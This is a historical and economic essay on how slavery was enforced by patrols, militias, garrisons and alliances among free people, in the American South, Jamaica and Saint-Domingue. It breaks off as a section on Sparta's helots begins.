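If the owner raises the reward from $5 to $15, the enslaved woman works well and collects it but still runs away, so the owner pays more and then has to chase her too. A reward of $35 would stop her from running, and so would $5 if patrols and neighbours cut her chance of escape to 20 per cent.

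Public policing spares the owner from paying most of the reward and the cost of pursuit. Lawrimore thinks this is why owners demanded a state that would help hold their slaves. But the model takes the amount of policing as given, so it does not explain why people who owned no slaves would agree to supply it.

### Slavery without the state's help

Slavery has existed in societies with hardly any state, and sometimes where the law forbade it. This does not refute the argument, because the third parties need not be officials. Patterson found slavery in some of the simplest known societies, where kin and neighbours could uphold it. He quotes a view among the Tuareg of the Sahara that a slave could take part in society only through his master, which could be true only if other Tuareg refused to deal with the slave directly.

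A legal ban may also have little effect if local people ignore it. Brazil outlawed the import of slaves in 1831 and declared new arrivals free, but traders landed hundreds of thousands more, and officials let planters keep them. When slaves fled in large numbers in the 1880s, by contrast, many townspeople and soldiers would not help the owners.

Where third parties were hostile, owners had to buy enforcement, and it was expensive. A week's advertisement in a New Orleans newspaper cost at least $4, before any reward or slave catcher's fee. Returning one fugitive from Harrisburg to Maryland cost over $233, about a fifth of the price of a $1,200 field hand, and McAllister's office charged it to the federal government. Owners also had to pay slave catchers enough to accept the risks of the work. George Alberti, a Philadelphia slave catcher, said he had been shot at least sixteen times. In 1851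 a Pennsylvania judge sentenced him to ten years' hard labour for kidnapping a free-born child, although a pardon released him in less than two.

Hummel's dissertation, *Deadweight loss and the American Civil War* (2001), concludes that southern slavery needed large subsidies from every level of government, and that slavery was at risk wherever slaves could easily run away. An owner without such help might still hold a few people in chains, or in a camp too remote to leave. But chained people do less work and guards cost money, so a planter could hardly have run a cane estate with two hundred field hands that way.

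## Slave patrols and militias in the American South

Southern legislatures drafted white men, including those who owned no slaves, to police the roads at night and to fight if slaves rebelled, so most owners did not have to hire their own enforcers. Almost every able-bodied white man belonged to the militia, a part-time army. Militia officers or the county court chose smaller patrols, often of four or five men, to watch slaves in ordinary times.

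English planters in Barbados had built an early version of this system. A 1660 law let militia captains call up as many as 20 men to chase bands of runaways. The colony also paid owners for slaves it executed, so that owners would not hide a rebel to save their investment.

Some of these planters moved to the Carolinas, and in 1704 South Carolina created the first slave patrol on the mainland. Its legislators feared that a foreign attack would draw the militia away and leave nobody to guard the slaves, so they set up a second force of ten-man parties to stay behind, ride between plantations and arrest any slave without a pass. The historian Gautham Rao calls the turn to patrols "a tacit admission that no single enslaver could handle things on their own" in History News Network's *The Prehistory of the Slave Patrol*, an extract from the 2026 book *White Power*.

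The patrols and the militia soon competed for men. Patrol duty excused a man from fighting, and critics complained that "the choicest and best men" were using it to avoid combat. In 1721, after two wars with Native nations had left the colony short of soldiers, the legislature let militia officers decide who would fight and who would patrol. By 1734 legislators admitted that the patrols did not keep all slaves in order.

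### How a patrol worked

A captain led each patrol around a fixed district, or beat. In 1859, patrols in Charlotte, North Carolina, worked from nine in the evening until daylight. Patrollers stopped the Black people they met and asked for a pass, a note from the owner permitting travel. They searched cabins for weapons and runaways, and broke up gatherings. They could whip, without trial, a slave who had no pass, giving up to 15 lashes in North Carolina and 20 in South Carolina.

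A man who missed his turn on patrol had to hire a substitute or pay a fine, which rose if he kept missing his turn. Some governments excused patrollers from local taxes or paid them a fee, while others gave them nothing.

Patrols could not watch every road, so legislators gave all white people the power to stop a slave who was away from home. Colonial South Carolina fined them 40 shillings for failing to use it. From 1819, North Carolina paid $5 to any white person who brought a runaway from another county to jail.

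Keeping every slave on the estate would have made policing easier, but owners needed slaves to carry goods and messages and to work on other estates. Written passes were a compromise between this need and the fear of revolt. They also gave slaves an excuse for being on the road, and those who could write sometimes forged them.

### Who served

In *Slave Patrols*, the historian Sally Hadden compared patrol lists with tax and census records from two Virginia counties in the eighteenth century. *Slaveholders on Guard* (Johnson, 2002), a review of the book, reports that she found slaveholders made up as many as two-thirds of early patrollers in Norfolk County and half of those in Amelia County, and that all the captains owned slaves. These findings challenged an older view that patrollers were mostly poor white men who enjoyed having power over slaves.

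These figures refute the older view for the two counties, but they don't show that slaveholders served out of proportion to their numbers. Slaveholding was common in eighteenth-century Virginia, so the patrols may have had about the same share of slaveholders as their neighbourhoods. Commonplace's *Investigating Patrollers*, another review, notes that the make-up of patrols began to change after the 1820s, although men of some means continued to serve. Hadden thinks they did so partly to watch poor white people's dealings with slaves.

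By 1860 about three-quarters of white families in the slave states owned no slaves. Even if slaveholders served in patrols and militias more often than their neighbours, the system depended heavily on non-slaveholders.

### Why men without slaves took part

The simplest explanation for why men patrolled is that the law compelled them, but the threat of a fine could only make them turn out. Many would clearly have preferred to stay at home. Eighty-three North Carolinians petitioned their county in 1825 to stop forcing men who owned no slaves to patrol. Nobody supervised most patrols closely, so a reluctant patroller could avoid a swamp where runaways might be hiding and still escape the fine.

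Pay was too low to explain much of why men patrolled. In 1856 a court in Forsyth County, North Carolina, gave two patrollers $40 each for four years' service, and another man complained in the local newspaper that he had received nothing. Money had some effect, since patrollers seem to have shirked more when they could earn higher wages elsewhere. The $5 reward for a runaway was more tempting, but patrollers earned it only for captures, not for routine patrols.

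Racial status may have mattered more. W. E. B. Du Bois, the American historian and sociologist, argued that white workers after the Civil War received a "public and psychological wage" that made up for low pay. A poor man on patrol before the war had a similar reward, because he could question and whip a rich man's slaves. This helps explain why some patrollers were so violent. It explains less well why men turned up at all, since a white man kept his status even if he skipped patrol.

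Some non-owners also hoped to buy slaves one day or expected to inherit them, which gave them a reason to protect slavery. But this hope was becoming less realistic. The share of southern white families that owned slaves fell from about 36 per cent in 1830 to 25 per cent in 1860, while the price of a field hand rose to $1,200 or more.

Fear of revolt gave non-owners a more immediate motive, since a revolt could kill them too. Lawrimore (2024) cites white women who confessed to one another that they lived in constant terror, and people who slept with pistols under their pillows. Owners worried even more about individual runaways, who cost them money.

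But even a frightened man preferred that others do the patrolling, so he could support compulsory patrols and still try to avoid his own turn. Fear probably led white voters to accept the draft, which got enough of them to serve.

Owners may also have used public goods to win their neighbours' help. Lawrimore suggests that fear of slaves may have influenced even public school funding. North Carolina is a good place to look for this, because the state paid for public schools throughout the 1840s and 1850s, and slave owners generally sent their own children to private ones.

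The state's Literary Fund distributed school money by "federal population", which counted each slave as three-fifths of a person, although the law barred slaves from the schools. Counties with many slaves therefore received more money for each white child. In 1841 six legislators proposed distributing the money by white population instead, and all six proposals failed. Governor Charles Manly called the arrangement wrong in 1850, but the representatives of slaveholding counties kept it.

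The median county had 2.5 slaves for each white man. In payment records for 1840 to 1860, one more slave per white man was associated with an extra 11 cents a year in state school funding for each white child. In the late 1850s, it was associated with another 13 cents from county school taxes. The combined 24 cents was about 15 per cent of average spending per child. Slave owners bore most of the local cost, since wealthy taxpayers paid about 85 per cent of county school taxes.

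Two rival explanations have little support. There is little sign that counties with more slaves valued education more, since they did not have more libraries or send more children to school. State money did not go disproportionately to counties with close elections either. In roughly the fifth of counties with the most slaves, local school taxes were also higher where a river offered an escape route, but state funding was not. Census figures for 1850 suggest that most southern states gave more school money to counties with more slaves.

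It is still hard to tell whether owners were paying for schools in return for policing. Owners paid a poll tax on each adult slave, so the same tax rate would raise more money per white child in a county with many slaves. The gap in school funding between counties with many slaves and those with few remains after adjusting for how much each county raised for general expenses, but the adjustment may not fully solve this problem. A father could also send his children to school and skip patrol. The schools may have made poor white people more grateful to the government, but there is no evidence yet that these people caught more runaways as a result. Compulsion and fear remain better explanations for why they patrolled.

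### What patrol duty cost

Hummel estimated the value of the time men spent on patrol from the fines for missing it. According to Econlib, an online economics library, his total was $4.5 million a year, a lower bound on the waste that enforcement caused. But the method could overstate the cost of the patrols themselves, because a man who patrolled instead of paying the fine may have valued his time at less than the fine.

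The South had about 4 million slaves in 1860, so $4.5 million comes to a little over $1 per slave. If the duty fell equally on the South's roughly 1.5 million white families, each gave up about $3 worth of time.

| Family | Value of patrolling for its slaves | Its share of the duty | Net gain or loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Owns 100 slaves | About $113 | $3 | Gains $110 |
| Owns 3 slaves | About $3 | $3 | About even |
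| Owns no slaves | $0 | $3 | Loses $3 |

The table counts only the protection of slave property. A family that owned no slaves might have thought safety from revolt was worth $3. But compulsory duty clearly moved costs from large owners to everyone else, who supplied about three-quarters of the time under these assumptions. As in Lawrimore's model, compulsory duty also gave owners less reason to reward slaves.

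Thornton (1994), a free-market economist, argues in *Slavery, Profitability, and the Market Process* that southern slavery lasted as long as it did because of patrol laws and limits on freeing slaves. The patrols probably saved owners too little money to have had that effect. An owner could have paid $1 a year per slave for guards, when a good field hand earned about $120. The power to compel people was worth more to owners than the wages it saved, because hired guards would have had no right to stop strangers or enter a neighbour's land, and each owner would have waited for others to hire them.

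*A New Perspective on Antebellum Slavery* (2001) finds that slave prices were associated with both kinds of law. This fits Thornton's argument, but states where slaves were worth more also had more reason to pass such laws.

### Three revolts

Patrols were supposed to discover revolts before they began. They failed to do so at Stono in 1739, on Louisiana's German Coast in 1811 and in Southampton County, Virginia, in 1831, so armed men had to defeat the rebels in the field. The numbers below are estimates, and some vary widely.

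| | Stono | German Coast | Southampton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebels at the peak | 60 to 100 | 200 to 500 | About 60 |
| Time until the first main fight | About 12 hours | About 36 hours | About 12 hours |
| First force to defeat them | Up to 100 planters and militiamen | About 80 planters and militiamen | About 20 local militiamen |
| White people killed | 20 to 25 | 2 | About 55 |
| Black people killed | About 40 | About 95 | 60 to more than 200 |

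Before dawn on Sunday, 9 September 1739, about 20 slaves broke into a store near the Stono River in South Carolina. They killed two men, took guns and marched towards Spanish Florida, where they could expect freedom. Others joined them. At about 11 a.m. William Bull, the colony's lieutenant governor, met the rebels by chance and escaped to raise the alarm. Local planters, many of whom had probably taken their guns to church, caught up with the rebels at about 4 p.m. and broke up the main group. Militiamen and Native allies hunted down most of the survivors.

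The legislature then declared the killings lawful, even when a white man had killed someone else's slave. Its 1740 slave code fined owners who left an estate without a white person on it, and let justices search plantations for hidden guns. Some slaves had helped defeat the revolt. One of them, July, had fought to protect his owner's family, and the legislature freed him.

The German Coast rebels came closer to outnumbering the forces against them. On the evening of 8 January 1811, slaves led by Charles Deslondes attacked Manuel Andry's plantation, about 35 miles up the Mississippi from New Orleans. They wounded Andry, killed his son and marched towards the city, gathering people from other estates. Many white families fled. Soldiers, sailors and militiamen from New Orleans reached the rebels' position before dawn on 10 January, but the rebels withdrew upriver. A few hours later, about 80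 men from across the river attacked and defeated the rebels.

The rebels had few guns, and most carried cane knives and other tools. White men killed about 95 people in the fighting, the pursuit and the executions that followed, and displayed heads on poles along the river. Free men of colour in New Orleans had offered their services to the governor, who put a company of them on duty. The enforcement coalition, meaning everyone who actively helped keep the slaves down, therefore included free men of colour as well as white people.

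Nat Turner, an enslaved preacher, began the Southampton revolt with six other men at about two in the morning on 22 August 1831. They went from farm to farm, killing white men, women and children and recruiting slaves. By early afternoon they were a few miles from Jerusalem, the county seat, where they could have found more weapons. A small militia party met them in a field and scattered most of them after a short fight. At dawn the next day, the remaining rebels approached the house of Simon Blunt, a planter whose slaves helped drive them off.

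About 3,000 militiamen and federal troops eventually gathered, far more than were needed to defeat 60 rebels. White men killed many Black people who had taken no part, perhaps 40 or perhaps well over 100. The courts hanged about 20 people, including Turner, who had hidden for over two months. The militia commander threatened to punish soldiers who killed prisoners. Owners had a financial reason to support him, because Virginia paid them for slaves the courts executed but not for those a mob killed.

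These revolts support the argument that masters were safe because free people could band together faster than slaves could. The Southampton militia defeated about three times its own number, and the men on the German Coast probably did at least as well. The rebel groups were still growing when the fighting began, so a slower response would have been more dangerous. But some of the enslaved at Stono and Southampton fought for their owners, so free people did not mount the defence alone.

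### Neglected patrols and forbidden trade

Between revolts, many white people neglected their duties. In a talk about his book, Rao (2026) says that most did not use their legal power to stop Black people in public. He concludes that "enslavers could not depend on one another". South Carolina's legislature relaxed its patrol laws as each scare faded from memory, then tightened them after the next.

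Slaves learned to exploit these habits. Johnson describes slaves who hid in woods or swamps early in the night and travelled after the patrollers, some of whom had been drinking, went to bed. Others ran home when a patrol chased them, because they expected their owner to keep it out. Owners wanted patrols on the roads, but many resented them on their own land. They often argued that patrollers had no right to follow slaves there, and most of the disputes that Hadden studied ended in the owners' favour.

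Trade also weakened enforcement. Slaves sold corn, meat and cotton, some of it stolen from their owners, to poor white people, who often paid in whiskey and had good reason not to report their suppliers. In 1846 planters near the Savannah River in South Carolina formed an association to stop the trade, which suggests that the law was not stopping it. Black and white people also socialized. In 1857 four patrollers in Wilmington, North Carolina, were hurt when they interrupted a party of slaves, free Black people and white people who were "fiddling and frolicking".

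Owners constantly complained that patrollers were poor, lazy or incompetent, while non-owners complained that rich men avoided the work. Hadden thinks southern ideas of honour made white men reluctant to strengthen the patrols. Another explanation, offered in the Commonplace review, is that many people thought the patrols already worked well enough. The complaints are also a biased record, since few people wrote to a newspaper or legislature to praise the patrols when nothing went wrong.

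A system with these faults could still prevent a successful revolt. Patrols that drank and went home early left slaves room to visit relatives, trade or hide for a few weeks. But a rebel army needed to stay together for days, and the militia could turn out within hours once it knew where to go. This protection depended on having enough white men nearby. In 1704 South Carolina's legislators had feared that a foreign war would draw them away. During the Civil War the Confederate army took many of them, and slaves began leaving for the Union lines.

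## Jamaica and Saint-Domingue: similar numbers, different outcomes

White men were much scarcer in the sugar colonies than in the American South. In British Jamaica and French Saint-Domingue, about nine people in ten were slaves, so a planter who called for help might find only a handful of armed neighbours nearby. Both colonies also exported sugar, and in both, more slaves died than were born, so planters kept buying more from Africa. But Jamaican planters held their slaves until Britain abolished slavery in the 1830s, soon after a large revolt in 1831–32. In Saint-Domingue, a revolt that began in 1791 ended slavery within about two years, and the former slaves later defeated an army that France sent to subdue them.

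| Colony and date | Slaves | White people | Free people of colour | Slaves per free person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jamaica, 1754 | 120,000 | 10,000 | About 3,000 | 9 |
| Saint-Domingue, 1754 | 170,000 | 14,000 | 5,000 | 9 |
| Jamaica, 1789 | 240,000 | 15,000 to 25,000 | 6,000 to 9,000 | 7 to 11 |
| Saint-Domingue, 1789 | 450,000 | 31,000 | 28,000 | 8 |

These figures are rough. Burnard and Graham's *Security, Taxation and the Imperial System in Jamaica, 1721–1782* puts Jamaica's slave population in 1750 at 150,000, while Sheridan's *The Slave Trade to Jamaica, 1702-1808* estimates it at 115,000.

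On these numbers, free people in Saint-Domingue were in no worse a position than those in Jamaica. The main difference was how many of them were people of colour, meaning people with African ancestry. In Saint-Domingue nearly half were by 1789, many of them descended from white men and enslaved women. In Jamaica the share was only 19 per cent in 1800, according to Burnard (2023) in *Plantation Slavery in the British Caribbean*.

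### What held Jamaica

Large sugar estates needed white men who would use violence against slaves for a wage. In the seventeenth century, many white men in the Caribbean preferred to farm, trade or rob Spanish ships. As land became more expensive, Burnard argues, rich planters offered them wages high enough to buy slaves of their own if they gave up the hope of an independent farm. A slave cost about £50 in the 1770s, roughly a good year's salary for an ordinary white man. Many of these men had been soldiers or worked on slave ships, so they were used to violence.

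The work was dangerous. When a runaway attacked the overseer Thomas Thistlewood in 1752, the slaves in his charge left him to fight alone. But men like Thistlewood depended on slavery for both their wages and their prospects, so the bargain gave them a stronger motive than most patrollers in the American South had.

Jamaican planters hired fewer white people than the government wanted. Deficiency laws fined estate owners who employed too few for the number of slaves they held, but many owners found the fine cheaper than another overseer's wages, so they paid it and used trusted slaves as drivers to supervise the field gangs. The colony also offered 300 acres to white settlers. One governor claimed that the colony had spent as much as £30,000 trying to bring in 700 families, though Burnard and Graham think his figures are inflated. Yellow fever and malaria killed so many newcomers that these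 schemes did little to raise the ratio of white people to slaves.

The planters had more success with the Maroons, communities of runaways and their descendants in the mountains. In the 1720s and 1730s, Maroons raided estates, took in runaways and kept planters out of much of the north. Between 1723 and 1738, the assembly passed at least 24 acts to raise expeditions against them, and Britain sent about 600 soldiers from Gibraltar. The planter and historian Edward Long put the cost of the expeditions at £240,000 over ten years. Later censuses counted only 664 Maroons, 273 of them men.

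The Maroons fought the British to a standstill, and in 1739 the governor made peace. According to *Slave Rebellions in the Caribbean* (Gott 2020), the Maroons received land, freedom and self-government. In return they agreed to hand over future runaways, help the king against his enemies and let two white residents live among them. Drimacus had reportedly made a similar deal with the citizens of Chios two thousand years earlier. After the peace, planters could expand into the north, and by 1768 the once marginal parish of St James had 21,749 slaves, more than any other parish.

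Regular troops and the Royal Navy were the other main protection. Britain paid for the ships and the soldiers' basic wages, but white Jamaicans also paid a substantial share of the cost. Their assembly added subsistence money for the soldiers, and their parishes built barracks. Over the century, taxes rose from 1–3 per cent of the colony's income to 6–8 per cent, and 60 to 70 per cent of the revenue was spent on defence. Thistlewood, who later bought a small property, complained about his taxes, but more about neighbours who paid less than they owed.

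This need for soldiers may have decided which side the planters took in the American Revolution. The sugar islands stayed loyal in 1776, although their assemblies shared many of the North Americans' objections to British taxes. In *An Empire Divided*, O'Shaughnessy (2000) argues that they did so because they needed protection from France and Spain, and even more from their own slaves. Island assemblies were paying to keep the king's troops while North Americans protested against quartering them.

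The planters had other reasons to be loyal, however. British tariffs protected their sugar from cheaper French competition, and many had gone to school in England or retired there. Fear of slaves also did not always make planters loyal. Slaves were a majority in South Carolina too, yet its planters joined the rebellion, although they could call on white men from neighbouring colonies by land and Jamaican planters could not. In his review of the book, James Robertson adds that the assemblies represented very few people. Overseers had to serve in the militia but could not vote, so their views are largely unknown.

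After Britain sent the 50th Regiment from Jamaica to North America in July 1776, slaves in the parish of Hanover planned a revolt that Burnard and Graham think might have been as extensive as the great rising of 1760. Colonial investigators often exaggerated plots, but the timing suggests that the planners thought the regiment's departure improved their chances.

### Tacky's revolt

The rising of 1760 was the hardest test Jamaica's defences faced in the eighteenth century. It is named after Tacky, a leader in the northern parish of St Mary, but it was a series of revolts across the island that lasted eighteen months. Brown (2020), in *Tacky's Revolt*, counts more than a thousand rebels, and AAIHS's *The Story of an Atlantic Slave War*, a review of his book, puts the number of fighters at about 1,500, roughly 1 per cent of the colony's slaves.

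Most of the organizers came from the Gold Coast, in what is now Ghana, and the colonists called them Coromantees. Many had fought in African wars. Apongo, whose owner called him Wager, had been a military leader there and a guest of the chief British agent at Cape Coast Castle before slavers captured him.

On the night of 7 April, Tacky and about 90 others gathered on an estate in St Mary. They killed the sentry at the fort in Port Maria and took four barrels of powder and about 40 working guns. By morning they were moving from estate to estate, killing white men. Meanwhile Zachary Bayly, a planter, collected nearly 130 white and Black people and attacked the rebels after they stopped to eat at eleven. He drove them into the woods within about twelve hours of their first move, much as the militia did at Stono and in Southampton.

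A contemporary letter in the University of Edinburgh's *Slave revolts in St Mary* describes the next week. Sixty horsemen patrolled the estates. Maroons attacked the rebels on 10 April but were outnumbered and withdrew. Regular soldiers then lined the edge of the wood while Maroons and other armed Black men went in, and on 14 April they killed Tacky and scattered his followers. By then the rebels were short of food and had killed several of their own people in quarrels.

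The danger was greater in the west. In late May, Apongo and others led a rising in Westmoreland, where more than a thousand men, women and children built a stronghold in the hills. On 29 May the rebels routed a militia party there. The Maroons hesitated to obey the governor's call, and Burnard and Graham suggest they were waiting to see who would win. The Maroons probably joined the British because so many troops were in the area. On 2 June soldiers of the 49th Regiment, militia from three parishes and two Maroon detachments attacked together and killed a great many rebels.

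If that reading is right, the garrison not only fought but also persuaded other enforcers that they would be joining the winning side. Maroons, like slaves deciding whether to join a revolt, had to judge which side would win, and the sight of regular soldiers persuaded them to side with the planters.

The rebels killed about 60 white people, and 60 free people of colour also died. More than 500 slaves died in battle, by execution or by suicide, and the colony transported about 500 more. Understanding Slavery's *Tacky's Rebellion* gives a different breakdown, with about 400 people executed and 600 sent to the Bay of Honduras, and estimates the property losses at £100,000.

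Historians disagree about how close the rebels came to winning. Burnard and Garrigus, in *The Horrible Lesson White Colonists Learned When Slaves Rebelled in Jamaica*, write that the revolt nearly succeeded. Brown thinks the balance of forces doomed it from the start. He is probably right that the rebels would have lost in the end, because Britain could have sent more troops by sea and the great majority of slaves had not joined. But the militia lost to the western rebels when it fought without regulars and Maroons, so the planters could hardly have held that part of the island alone.

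The war with France may have misled the rebels. They had reason to think it would distract Britain, and in one sense it did, but it had also filled Jamaica with soldiers and sailors who were available to fight the rebels.

Afterwards the lieutenant governor asked the king for more regular troops, and the assembly stopped paying for white settlement and spent the money on soldiers. It banned obeah, a set of African spiritual practices that some rebel leaders had used to bind and protect their followers, and promised freedom to informers. It also passed laws that made whiteness a main qualification for civil rights. Jamaican planters were therefore insulting free people of colour while coming to depend on them for militiamen. But they treated a few wealthy, English-educated people of mixed ancestry almost as white.

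### How Saint-Domingue's free people divided

For most of the century, planters in Saint-Domingue seemed just as secure. In 1758 they executed Macandal, an escaped slave whom they blamed for a mass poisoning. Burnard and Garrigus think anthrax and spoiled food caused the deaths. Planters in both colonies concluded that repression worked and that slave revolts would always fail. Some in Saint-Domingue wished the law would let them be as harsh as the Jamaicans.

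When the French Revolution began in 1789, each group of free people in Saint-Domingue tried to use it for its own rival aims, which Scott (2018) describes in *The Common Wind*. Planters and merchants wanted freedom from the king's ministers, while free people of colour wanted equality with white people. Poorer white men often supported the revolution against royal officials and rich planters, but most opposed equality for people of colour.

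These quarrels turned violent before the slaves rose. In 1790 a colonial assembly claimed the right to make its own laws, and the governor used troops to break it up. Vincent Ogé, a wealthy merchant of colour, led about 300 men in a revolt for political rights, and the white authorities broke him on the wheel in February 1791. In March soldiers of the royal garrison in Port-au-Prince murdered their colonel.

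Free people of colour were a dangerous group for the planters to fight. They owned perhaps a quarter of the colony's slaves and supplied a large part of the militia and most of the rural police who hunted runaways. White colonists were therefore at war with many of the men they relied on to catch runaway slaves.

In May 1791 the French National Assembly granted political rights to a small number of free people of colour. White colonists refused to obey the decree. That summer, slaves on the northern sugar estates were planning a revolt. When slaves from many estates met on 14 August, someone read out a false report that the king had given slaves three free days a week and that the planters were hiding the law. Whoever wrote the report knew that free people were quarrelling about decrees from France.

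The rising began on the night of 22 August 1791. Slaves burned cane fields and houses across the northern plain, killed white people and collected weapons. Contemporaries soon estimated the number of rebels at between 10,000 and 80,000. Within two months the rebels had burned more than a thousand estates. In the west, free men of colour defeated white forces and recruited some slaves, and white colonists also armed slaves.

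France sent reinforcements, but as Scott notes, its troops had still not ended the revolt almost a year later. In April 1792 the French government gave all free men of colour equal rights, hoping that they would help to restore order. It sent commissioners, led by Léger-Félicité Sonthonax and Étienne Polverel, to enforce the law with about 6,000 soldiers. White troops and men of colour then fought together in the north, and in January 1793 they drove the rebels out of many of their camps.

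### Emancipation as a bid for soldiers

In early 1793 France went to war with Britain and Spain. Spain, which held the eastern part of the island, offered freedom, weapons and pay to rebels who would fight for it. Most of the leading rebels accepted, including Toussaint Louverture, a former slave who became the revolution's most successful general. Many planters preferred British rule to the French Republic and invited Britain to invade.

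In June the new French governor, François-Thomas Galbaud, led sailors and white colonists against the commissioners in Le Cap, the main northern town. The commissioners were losing, so they offered freedom to slaves who would fight for them. Several thousand rebels from outside the town accepted. Much of Le Cap burned, and thousands of white people fled by sea. On 29 August Sonthonax declared all slaves in the north free, and Polverel extended emancipation to the rest of the colony during the autumn. France abolished slavery in all its colonies in February 1794.

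Sonthonax disliked slavery but promised to preserve it when he arrived in 1792. He abolished it when two foreign powers were threatening the colony and he had few soldiers available besides the slaves. This is strong evidence for the services version of the claim about rule, since the commissioners needed military service from slaves, who could withhold it or offer it to Spain. However, slaves had this bargaining power because free people were fighting one another. Two years earlier, no French official had been willing to abolish slavery in return for military service.

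Toussaint joined the French in 1794 and helped drive out the Spanish. The British held several ports until 1798. According to Geggus's *The British Army and the Slave Revolt*, Britain sent more than 20,000 soldiers to the colony, and more than half died, mostly of yellow fever and malaria.

By 1801 Toussaint governed the whole island. Napoleon Bonaparte sent his brother-in-law, Charles Leclerc, to take it back, and about 20,000 French soldiers began landing in early 1802. After three months of hard fighting, most of the Black generals submitted. Leclerc arrested Toussaint, who died in a French prison, and used the other generals to disarm the population.

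By autumn, yellow fever had killed so many French soldiers that Leclerc relied heavily on Black troops. These troops had learned that France had restored slavery in its colony of Guadeloupe, and they expected the same in Saint-Domingue. In October the leading generals changed sides. Leclerc died of fever in November. When war with Britain resumed in 1803, the Royal Navy cut off supplies to his successor, and the last major French force surrendered that November. Jean-Jacques Dessalines, one of the generals who had changed sides, declared Haiti independent on 1 January 1804.

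### Whether the split made the difference

The comparison seems to support the argument that masters depend on one another. Free people in Jamaica held together in 1760 and won, while those in Saint-Domingue fought one another and lost. But two cases can differ in many ways, and historians have offered several other reasons for the rebels' victory in Saint-Domingue.

Disease is the most familiar of these. It did enormous damage to the British and French armies in Saint-Domingue, but it was just as bad in Jamaica, where white people died so fast that settlement schemes failed. The main fighting in Jamaica in 1760 lasted only weeks, too short for fever to destroy an army. In Saint-Domingue the free did not win quickly, so they had to rely on newly arrived European soldiers year after year. Disease therefore helps explain why nobody reconquered the colony, but it does much less to explain why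 the rebels survived the autumn of 1791.

Both colonies also had mountains where rebels could hide, but Saint-Domingue was about two and a half times as large, and its land border let the Spanish supply rebels directly. In Jamaica, the Maroons knew the mountains best, and they fought on the planters' side. Saint-Domingue's colonists had made peace with a small band of runaways near the border in 1785, but they had no comparable force. Geography made some difference, but much of its effect depended on whom the planters and their enemies could recruit.

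African military experience does not explain the different outcomes well. The rebels in Saint-Domingue included veterans of civil wars in the kingdom of Kongo, but Jamaica's Coromantees had been soldiers too. By Sheridan's figures, Jamaica kept about 65,000 newly imported Africans in the 1750s, equal to more than half its enslaved population in 1750. Military experience probably made rebels in both places harder to defeat.

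Toussaint was an exceptional general and politician, and the revolution might have ended differently without him. But he was not the main leader in 1791, and he had two years of war in which to learn and to train an army, while Tacky had one week. Jamaica may have had men of equal ability whom the militia killed before they could show it.

The size of the rising is a more serious alternative explanation. In the muster example, even a united militia loses to a large enough revolt, and the revolt on the northern plain in August 1791 may have been that large. Tens of thousands of people rose there within weeks, compared with 1,000 to 1,500 in Jamaica over a year and a half. If Jamaican slaves had risen on that scale, Bayly's 130 people would have been useless, however united white Jamaicans were.

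The split probably contributed to the size of the rising. Slaves in the north had watched soldiers, planters and men of colour fight for two years. They had good reason to think that help would come slowly, and the false report about free days gave many of them a reason to act at the same moment. But the rising was also very well planned, and the northern plain had many large estates close together. A skilful conspiracy might have produced a very large revolt there even in a quiet year.

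White colonists in French Martinique also fought a small civil war in 1790, between planters and the merchants of Saint-Pierre. Most free men of colour took the planters' side, and no general slave revolt followed. A quarrel among white people may therefore have been less dangerous than one that drove free people of colour, with their weapons and military training, out of the enforcement coalition.

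In the mid-1790s, revolts broke out in Guadeloupe, Grenada, St Vincent and St Lucia. Gott (2020), in *Slaves and ‘Free Coloureds’ in the French Islands of the Caribbean*, attributes them to a global war that had broken down military control. In Grenada, the planter Julien Fédon, a free man of colour, led French-speaking free people and slaves against the British. They held most of the island for over a year and wrecked its economy, but Britain eventually sent enough troops to defeat them. So a deep split among the free could start a long war without determining its outcome.

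Jamaica faced a smaller test in 1795, when one group of Maroons went to war with the government. About 5,000 troops fought no more than 300 Maroons, and the campaign nearly bankrupted the colony. But few slaves joined the Maroons, other Maroon communities stayed out of the war, and the planters kept control. They could withstand the loss of one ally while the regular army and the rest of the free population supported them.

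The French defeat in 1803 comes closest to contradicting the enforcers version, because Leclerc's French troops were not fighting one another and still lost. But Leclerc was trying to conquer people who had been free for nine years and owned tens of thousands of muskets, rather than defending a working slave society. Many of his enforcers came from that population, and when they left he could not replace them. Saint-Domingue's slaves had gained their military power earlier, while the free were divided, and the French could not take it away even when united.

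The split therefore looks like a major reason the revolt survived from 1791 to 1793, along with the revolt's great size. Foreign war then brought the slaves freedom, because three governments were competing for Black soldiers. Disease and the former slaves' own army did most to make that freedom permanent.

### When a revolt unites the free

A revolt can also unite quarrelling free people, which makes it harder to tell what caused what. Before 1760, Jamaica's assembly and its governors had fought bitterly over power. After Tacky's revolt, white Jamaicans agreed to heavier taxes and a larger garrison. A historian who looked only at their unity in 1770 might conclude that it had prevented a successful revolt, even though much of it was a result of Tacky's failed one.

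The slaves' rising had some of the same effect in Saint-Domingue. White people in Le Cap attacked free men of colour in the first days, then enlisted them to defend the town. The French equality law of April 1792 was a larger attempt to win their support, and the victories of January 1793 suggest that it might have worked if the foreign war had not begun.

Many white colonists would not accept that alliance even when they were in great danger. In the autumn of 1791, with much of the northern plain already burned, leading white colonists in the west signed agreements promising political equality to free men of colour. White opponents of the agreements in Port-au-Prince would not honour them. Fighting broke out there in November, a fire destroyed much of the town, and both sides went on recruiting slaves.

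## Sparta and the helots

The Spartans also relied on free people whom they refused to treat as equals, but their rule lasted for about three centuries. They controlled Laconia, the region around Sparta in southern Greece, and Messenia, the richer farmland across the mountains to the west. Three main groups lived there.

- The Spartiates were the full citizens. They lived in a cluster of villages at Sparta, and the men trained for war and ate together every evening in dining groups called messes.
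- The perioikoi ("those who live around") were free people who ran their own towns and fought in Sparta's army, but had no vote in its decisions. Cartledge and Spawforth, in *Boundaries*, note that they farmed poorer land and supplied services the Spartiates could not do without.
- The helots farmed the Spartiates' land and could not leave it.

Helot farming gave the Spartiates time to train. Every citizen had to bring barley flour, wine, cheese and figs to his mess each month, and he lost his citizenship if he could not. Hodkinson estimates in *Spartiates, helots and the direction of the agrarian economy* that the average household had about 20 hectares of land, and he thinks the helots handed over a share of the crop. The seventh-century BC Spartan poet Tyrtaeus said that the conquered Messenians gave up half. A Spartiate without helots would soon have lost his citizenship, whereas a Jamaican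 planter who lost all his slaves would have been poor but still a member of the ruling group.

Orlando Patterson found that attempts to enslave a whole conquered people on its own land "were almost always disastrous failures". Hodkinson suggests that Sparta succeeded in Messenia because the wealthy Messenians fled, leaving the farmers without leaders. Other historians doubt that the Spartans enslaved the Messenians all at once.

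### How many helots there were

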